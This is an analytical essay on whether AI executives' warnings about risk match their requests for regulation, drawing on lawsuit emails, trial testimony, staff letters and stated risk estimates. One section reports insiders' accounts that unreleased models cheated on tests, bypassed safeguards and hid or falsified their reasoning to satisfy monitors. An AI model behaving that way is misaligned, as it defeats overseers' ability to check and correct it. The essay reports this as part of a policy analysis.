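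Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend the delay will be a better test than the delay itself. An extension when a rival was about to overtake the company would be much harder to explain as marketing. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough, but he has not said how much improvement would be enough. Anthropic could give METR a list of the required improvements before training starts and let METR publish whether the company made them.

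## Private emails, court testimony and staff accounts

Executives decide which pauses and safety measures to announce, but they have less control over old emails that come out in court or what former colleagues say about them. If their public warnings about AI were insincere, they should have sounded calmer in private.

Most of the private records come from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which accused them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Both sides chose what to publish. Musk needed emails in which the founders promised to work for humanity, and OpenAI wanted ones in which Musk asked for money and control. A founder who wrote as many dismissive messages about AI as alarmed ones could look consistently alarmed if his opponent's lawyers published only the alarmed ones.

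Musk's lawyers quoted a November 2017 line from Brockman's private diary about wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI responded in *The truth Elon left out* by printing more of that day's notes. But in December 2024 OpenAI had made its own selection of private documents, including Musk's doubts about the non-profit structure.

The writer of a private message may also want to please its reader. When witnesses testified in 2026 about the events of 2015, they knew how valuable OpenAI had become, and people who leave a company after a quarrel may remember the worst of it.

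These records also contain much more about OpenAI than about its rivals. The nearest equivalent from Anthropic is the private version of its August 2026 risk report, which was more worrying than the public one. A company that exaggerated the danger for publicity would have made the public version more worrying.

### What Altman wrote to Musk in 2015

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, after publishing his two posts on the danger of superhuman AI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit to make sure the technology belonged to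 the world, and said they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

The email is consistent with Altman's public posts, but it also shows that he was thinking of building the machine himself, which the posts left out. It is strong evidence that competition shaped OpenAI from the start, because he named a rival as the reason to begin. It is weaker evidence that he was afraid of AI. He was asking for help from a man who seven months earlier had called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence, so he had good reason to sound worried whatever he believed.

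Altman's promise about regulation is even less informative, because he made it in passing, about laws that nobody had written and a laboratory that did not yet exist. It does show that he expected Musk to want regulation.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Its last point concerned a "regulation letter" they had evidently discussed before. Altman wanted to release the letter once the laboratory was under way, with a message saying that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk replied "Agree on all". The Decoder described this as postponing the letter to fit OpenAI's progress.

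Altman may have thought that people would listen more to someone who was building AI, and he wrote that more people would support the letter once it was out. He may also have wanted good publicity for the new laboratory, or time to set it up before any law arrived. He had already asked for regulation in public and published detailed constraints months earlier, so he wasn't hiding his view. But the message he planned would have suggested that founding the laboratory had made him think about constraints. This is moderate evidence for the publicity explanation, though it concerns how he promoted a policy and doesn't show that he was pretending to fear AI. OpenAI's launch announcement that December did not ask for regulation.

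Altman's plans for OpenAI's rules are better evidence that he feared AI. In October he suggested a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November he proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. These rules would have restricted his own organisation, although he and Musk would have sat on the board that enforced them. In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress not to give the government such a second key. Altman could have believed throughout that dangerous releases needed a check, while disagreeing with regulators about who should have the power to stop them.

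### What the founders feared, 2016 to 2018

In January 2016 Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-source AI would not magically solve the safety problem, and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He was not promoting a bill at the time, and he signed the public statement on extinction risk seven years later. But DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for researchers, so he also had a commercial reason to object. His email is moderate evidence that he worried about AI long before he proposed any rules for it.

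Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought it would be fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI's public and private statements differed mainly on motive. Publicly, OpenAI presented its openness as a way to benefit everyone. In March, when a Wired fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman acknowledged in his draft answer that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he didn't mention recruitment.

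By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They said OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure could let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI any further until they committed to staying.

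This email is stronger evidence of sincere fear than anything Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, because the two men risked losing an important donor by sending it. But they would have gained power if Musk had less, and they confessed that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions. The danger they described was also that one person would control AI, rather than that AI would escape everyone's control. Brockman and Altman returned to who holds power in their statement of November 2026.

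Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied only that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. If two close colleagues could not tell what he wanted, outsiders should be careful about inferring it from his speeches. The exchange gives weak support to Gary Marcus's view that Altman adapts to his audience.

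In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He said the company should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. In the same passage, he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wanted OpenAI to "be perceived" as providing a public good. Safety was therefore both a goal and a competitive advantage, a mix of moral and commercial motives like the one in Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists. OpenAI chose to publish this email, which flatters Brockman.

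Brockman also believed OpenAI was on track to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. That helps explain how he could fear catastrophe and still want to expand quickly. It also fits the explanation that new evidence changed his mind, since eight years later he was asking for limits because the problem remained unsolved.

Regulation hardly comes up in the compiled emails after June 2015. Brockman suggested giving governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice" but didn't say what the advice should be. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, so neither side had much reason to publish emails about laws. We therefore can't tell from these emails whether any founder privately wanted the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023.

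### The trial of 2026

Musk was the first witness when the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Savitt implied that Musk's concern grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

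The exhibits partly support Savitt. In December 2016 Musk wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. In July 2017, within a week of telling state governors that regulators would have to make companies pause, he warned his co-founders that China would do whatever it took to obtain their work, and said this might be another reason to change course. In February 2018 he planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

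But Musk had also written in November 2015 that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He later gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars. The private record is therefore moderate evidence that his fear was sincere, and strong evidence that he wanted to beat Google. It contains no rule he wanted governments to adopt, so it can't explain why he has since asked them for so little.

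Altman testified on 12 May that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control when he died, Altman said, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). According to DW, Musk's lawyers then attacked Altman's honesty, citing a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and seven former OpenAI officials who called him untrustworthy. Asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so."

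Several of those witnesses had worked closely with Altman, and they testified under oath. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) names Sutskever, Helen Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, among the people whose testimony the lawyers used. Their testimony lends some support to Marcus's reading of Altman, but someone can mislead colleagues about company business and still believe that AI is dangerous. The witnesses had also fallen out with Altman, and Musk's lawyers chose which passages to use.

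On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the outcome doesn't help to decide who was telling the truth. Musk said he would appeal.

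### Former board members and staff

Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI reinstated him within days. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an independent review had found the dismissal was not about product safety or the pace of development.

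If Toner is right, the board could not properly check the safety work that Altman had described to the Senate. Her account is moderate evidence that his public assurances were too favourable, but it doesn't show that he privately thought AI was safe, because someone who feared AI could still hide his company's shortcomings. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded that companies could not reliably govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them.

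In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public when other channels failed. Six signed anonymously, which suggests they expected to suffer for speaking out. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

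The letter is moderate evidence that staff saw more danger than the company disclosed. That counts against the idea that companies exaggerate the risks for publicity, at least for OpenAI in 2024.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had worked on policy at OpenAI. When he resigned, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back departing employees' shares, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Kokotajlo was willing to give up far more than the executives have risked by making speeches, so dismissing his account as a grudge would be unfair.

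In August 2024 two former OpenAI employees wrote to California's leaders about SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) quoted Altman's 2015 promise to support all regulation and complained that he opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table". They argued that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. To the claim that developers would leave the state, they replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

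The overlap with OpenAI's voluntary promises is a stronger part of their case than the 2015 email, because a casual promise to support all regulation can't bind anyone to every future bill. A company that already meant to take those precautions had less to lose from a law that required them, especially if its competitors had to obey it too. This is moderate evidence against both the competition explanation and the idea that OpenAI only objected to rules for less powerful models. OpenAI could still have had reasonable grounds for opposing the bill's other provisions, such as the attorney general's power to sue.

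### The employees' petition

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of 28 July 2026, was public from the start, but it shows what people with access to unpublished models were willing to sign. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures as of 2 August.

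Signing was safer for OpenAI and Anthropic employees than it had been in 2024, because they were agreeing with management. Amodei signed, both companies issued statements of support, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text, according to Axios.

Signatures from Meta are better evidence. Fortune lists Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, among the signatories. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article the day the statement appeared, arguing that the main danger was too few people controlling AI. Sutskever also signed, but he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a smaller laboratory that could catch up if the leaders slowed down.

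People at companies with different commercial interests agreed on the petition soon after several alarming incidents, which moderately supports the explanation that new evidence about risk changed minds. The petition is much weaker evidence of which laws they wanted, because they asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown and proposed no duty that a company would have to obey. Employees who wanted a halt could sign it, and so could those who expected never to need those means. According to SmarterX, OpenAI meanwhile had an internal target of 2028 for AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research.

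### Doubts about the unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that researchers had no technical solution. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

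The sources described two problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing its safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

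An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Six days later, Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model. VandeHei and Allen noted that this confirmed part of the report.

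Of these records, Mills's report best supports the explanation that new evidence changed minds, because her sources described particular failures in models that the public had not seen. It also counts against the publicity explanation, since her sources were more worried in private than their companies were in public. But two dozen people can't represent thousands of employees, and worried employees had more reason to talk to a reporter.

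The report is also better evidence about staff than about their leaders. The researchers and employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. If they are right, Altman and Amodei may be less frightened than the people who work for them. But the executives could share these fears and believe that stopping alone would only help a rival.

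The dispute over internal models affects which law would work. Amodei's November proposal covers models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's June plan tied CAISI's tests to public release, so the company could have avoided testing its most powerful model by never releasing it.

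## Stated risk estimates set beside regulatory positions

Dated public statements by Altman, Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Huang allow a rough check of whether their requests for regulation follow what they say about risk, by comparing the six men with each other and each man's own statements over time. The check is rough because three of them have given no percentage estimate of risk, and the other three gave percentages for different events.

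### The numbers and the events they refer to

"P(doom)" is AI researchers' term for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance that AI would end humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent. In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put Musk's estimate "as high as 20%". *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) still gave it as 10 to 20 per cent in September 2026.

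Amodei's estimate covers more outcomes than Musk's. In a 2023 podcast he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, including through misuse by people and governments. In September 2025 he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei would count a dictator using AI to take permanent power as a catastrophe, but not as the end of humanity. So his figure can be higher than Musk's even if he thinks extinction is less likely than Musk does.

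Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a 0 per cent chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had recently advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang's estimate covers only the next four years, so someone who put the risk at 20 per cent over the whole century could almost agree with him.

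Deadlines can make similar numbers mean very different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10 per cent. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade would be about 1 per cent a year:

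1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.01

Christiano's estimate of the annual risk is up to ten times Hubinger's, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Neither man runs a company, and their employers' chief executives have not adopted their figures.

Nobody has a good method for producing these numbers. Hinton called estimates like his own "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5 per cent, and the mean was 14.4 per cent. Musk and Amodei are therefore more worried than the typical researcher was in 2023, but not extraordinarily so.

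In his November 2026 essay Amodei objects to the idea that building AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, an executive's estimate partly reflects the laws he expects. Suppose he thinks the chance of disaster is 5 per cent with a licensing law and 30 per cent without one. If he gives the law an 80 per cent chance of passing, his overall estimate is:

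0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent

If an election cuts the law's chances of passing to 20 per cent, his risk estimate rises to 25 per cent, though he has learned nothing new about AI. He has as much reason to want the law as before, since it would still reduce the risk by 25 percentage points. An interviewer could better judge whether his policy follows his beliefs by asking for his risk estimates with and without the law. None of the six executives has published both estimates.

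### Executives who have given only words

Altman has avoided stating the risk as a percentage. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, though he thought it was probably decades away. In January 2023 he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and that May he and two colleagues thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years. His Senate testimony in May 2025 was far more cheerful, but that October he said the risk was "big enough to take seriously". By September 2026 he was warning that AI progress could "go very badly" in two ways (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*), and he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable.

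Hassabis said in February 2024 that the risk from AI was above zero and worth researching carefully. In 2025 he thought AGI was only a "handful of years away" and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Sundar Pichai, his boss at the time, said that year that the biggest risk could be missing out, but later called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he expected people to work harder to prevent a catastrophe as it became more likely.

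In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and finds it surprising that so many AI developers talk of doom. Amodei gave a similar timeline in January 2026, writing that AI might be more capable than everyone in "only 1–2 years", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. By 2026, all the executives who gave dates expected very powerful AI within a few years, so their timelines can't explain why they want different laws.

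### The statements in one table

The table codes each executive's statements by four rules.

- **Danger** is high if he gives a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at least a 10 per cent chance, or says that AI could end humanity or escape human control with catastrophic results. It is medium if he takes seriously a danger that could kill many people but goes no further, or says only that the risk of catastrophe deserves attention. It is low if he dismisses such warnings or talks mainly about other harms.
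- **Nearness** refers to AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It is near if he expects that within five years, middle if within five to ten, and far if later.
- **Step** is the position on the strictness scale from 0 (no new rules) to 6 (a halt or ban). Only what he wants to apply unconditionally counts, and a range becomes its midpoint. A company's formal position counts as its leader's. The table omits remarks that named neither a bill nor a mechanism, and the White House Accord, because all the companies signed it.
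- Only statements from the period count. A warning from 2023 does not carry over to 2025.

| Executive | Period | Danger | Nearness | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015 | High | Far | 5 |
| | 2023 | High | Middle | 4 |
| | 2025 | Medium | Near | 2 |
| | June 2026 | High | Near | 3 |
| | November 2026 | High | Near | 1 |
| Amodei | 2023 | High | Near | 4 |
| | October 2024 to January 2026 | High | Near | 2 |
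| | June 2026 | High | Near | 4 |
| | November 2026 | High | Near | 5 |
| Musk | 2017 | High | Not stated | 5 |
| | 2023 | High | Middle | 6 |
| | 2024 | High | Near | 4 |
| | 2025 to 2026 | High | Near | No specific rule |
| Hassabis | 2023 | High | Middle | 1 |
| | July 2026 | Medium | Near | 1 |
| Zuckerberg | 2025 | Low | Near | 0 |
| | 2026 | Low | Near | 1 |
| Huang | 2026 | Low | Not stated | 0 |

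Whoever rates the stated danger in a table like this already knows what regulation each man asked for, which can bias the ratings. Hassabis drops from high to medium mainly because he signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023 and wrote a more measured essay in 2026, and probably not because he became less worried.

### Do the most worried ask for the strictest rules?

Executives who describe a greater danger from AI tend to ask for stricter rules. This comparison uses each executive's latest position and leaves out Musk, who has proposed no specific rule since 2024. The other five form ten pairs, and in eight of these one man describes a greater danger than the other. The more worried man asks for the stricter rule in five of the eight pairs, and the two men ask for equally strict rules in the other three.

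However, five people is a very small sample. If we assigned the same five steps (5, 1, 1, 1 and 0) at random, one assignment in five would match the order of stated danger this well. Adding Musk weakens the pattern further. If his silence counts as a 0, he asks for less than both Hassabis and Zuckerberg despite describing a greater danger than either.

Whether the pattern looks weak or fairly strong depends on Altman's entry for November 2026, which rests on an unclear sentence in one proposal. If the sentence means that he wanted governments to enforce his limits on superintelligence, his score would be 5 instead of 1. The more worried executive would then ask for the stricter rule in seven of the eight pairs, and only one random assignment of scores in fifteen would do as well.

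Even a strong pattern linking risk estimates to regulatory requests would not show that belief causes the requests, because ranking the executives by business model gives nearly the same order. The title of Hong (2026), *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, indicates that Huang suspects the warnings serve some other purpose.

### Do positions move when the stated danger moves?

The executives' changes of position on regulation mostly did not follow changes in their own stated beliefs about risk. The table contains eleven changes of position: four by Altman, three each by Amodei and Musk, and one by Zuckerberg. The stated danger moved in the same direction in only two, both by Altman. He described a smaller danger and asked for weaker rules in 2025, then reversed both in 2026. In the other nine, the stated danger stayed in the same category.

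Those two matches depend on the single entry for Altman's stated risk in 2025. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and never withdrew it, so another reader could still code his stated risk as high in 2025, and none of the eleven changes would then match. A reader who gives more weight to his optimistic testimony could code it as low, and the two matches would remain.

A three-category risk scale also can't show an increase in concern once someone is in the top category. Amodei was already rated high in 2023, but by June 2026 he was describing cyber dangers he could demonstrate rather than ones he expected. On a finer scale, his two most recent changes in position would probably count as responses to a rise in stated danger. A finer scale would not explain his move from 4 to 2 in 2024, when he described no less danger than before.

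The period from 2023 to 2025 is the best test of whether positions on regulation follow stated risk, because several positions softened. Amodei's risk estimate went from a range of 10 to 25 per cent to a single figure of 25 per cent, and Musk's stayed at about 20 per cent. Neither man described a smaller risk, but Amodei asked for less regulation and Musk stopped asking for any particular regulation. Something other than stated risk must explain those changes. Altman's language became more hopeful, but he also expected very powerful AI much sooner.

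### The timing of other causes

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump took office and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made American companies' lead look much smaller. An executive who softened his position that spring could have been following the new president or reacting to a new competitor, and we can't tell which from the dates.

| Event | Positions that changed soon afterwards | Changes that the event can't explain |
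|---|---|---|
| Trump's inauguration and DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI asked for preemption in March, and Altman gave mild testimony in May | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Anthropic turned to transparency that October |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks, April 2026 | OpenAI and Amodei published testing plans in June, and Hassabis in July | Altman called for an international regulator in February |
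| The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Altman backed a slowdown that month, and Amodei did in September | The testing plans of June came first |
| The midterm elections, 3 November 2026 | Amodei and Altman both proposed limits on 30 November | Both had called for a slowdown in September |

The entries for 2024 are the most useful because OpenAI and Anthropic both retreated from stricter positions before January 2025, when the new president took office and DeepSeek released R1. Neither event can have started the retreat, although both may have prolonged it. R1's release also affected the two companies' requests differently. Amodei responded that month with an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while his position on domestic rules stayed at 2.

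On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. The next day Altman and Amodei publicly opposed that position and asked the Security Council for shared safety standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Altman also denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that forced it to make rash decisions. If he meant it, competition gives OpenAI less reason to wait for other companies to agree before it slows down. ABC News also reported that both companies had released new models since they called for a slowdown.

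DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so studying more American executives would not separate the effects of the two events. Studying people who experienced only one of them would help. The head of a European laboratory, for example, faced DeepSeek's competition without a new government at home, although Trump's trade policy affected Europe too.

Zuckerberg and Huang might serve as a comparison group, since they lived through the same events and changed much less. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). His refusal to join the others suggests that the events of that summer alone were not enough to change a position. But his beliefs and business already differed from Altman's and Amodei's, so we can't tell which made him react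 differently. A causal estimate would need many more people and possible causes that occurred at different times.

### What systematic studies have measured

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry shapes American policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. The experts mainly feared that industry would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks accuses Anthropic of a different kind of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks burdensome rules. The interviews predate most of the reversals of 2025 and 2026, and they recorded experts' opinions rather than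 companies' actions.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Altman and Zuckerberg have both used the national interest argument when talking about China. But a study that collects instances of capture can't show how often companies ask for rules that would restrict them.

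Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found less sign of regulatory capture in public comments. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI and analysed the 2,664 left after removing short submissions, mass campaigns and unusable files. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, but companies also meet officials in private. Tran and colleagues counted citations, so their results don't show which companies wanted stricter rules.

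*Unmitigated?* (2026) estimated that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. This contrast is consistent with developers warning either sincerely or for publicity. If every company that uses AI could profit by warning about it, more of them would presumably do so, but frontier developers may gain more from such warnings than a bank would. Few of the companies that acknowledged any risks mentioned misalignment, the danger that Amodei and Altman stress.

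*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined the annual reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including a close reading of 444 sentences about AI risk from filings for 2024. Investors can sue a company over a misleading filing, which makes these statements more credible than a speech. But lawyers often list every conceivable risk to protect the company. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither was public in 2024.

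*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) comes closer to studying the executives. It analyzes in detail two texts by each author it selected, which is enough to study a person's ideas but not to follow a change of position over eleven years.

None of these studies compares the same executives' warnings with their requests to government over time. The table above would be better if one team coded only the warnings and another coded only the requests, both with names and dates removed. As a related safeguard, Tran and colleagues had four people independently mark citations in a sample of comments. Their agreement on where the citations were was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Coders would probably agree less about whether Altman sounded worried in 2025, and their disagreement would measure how much the result depends on that one entry.
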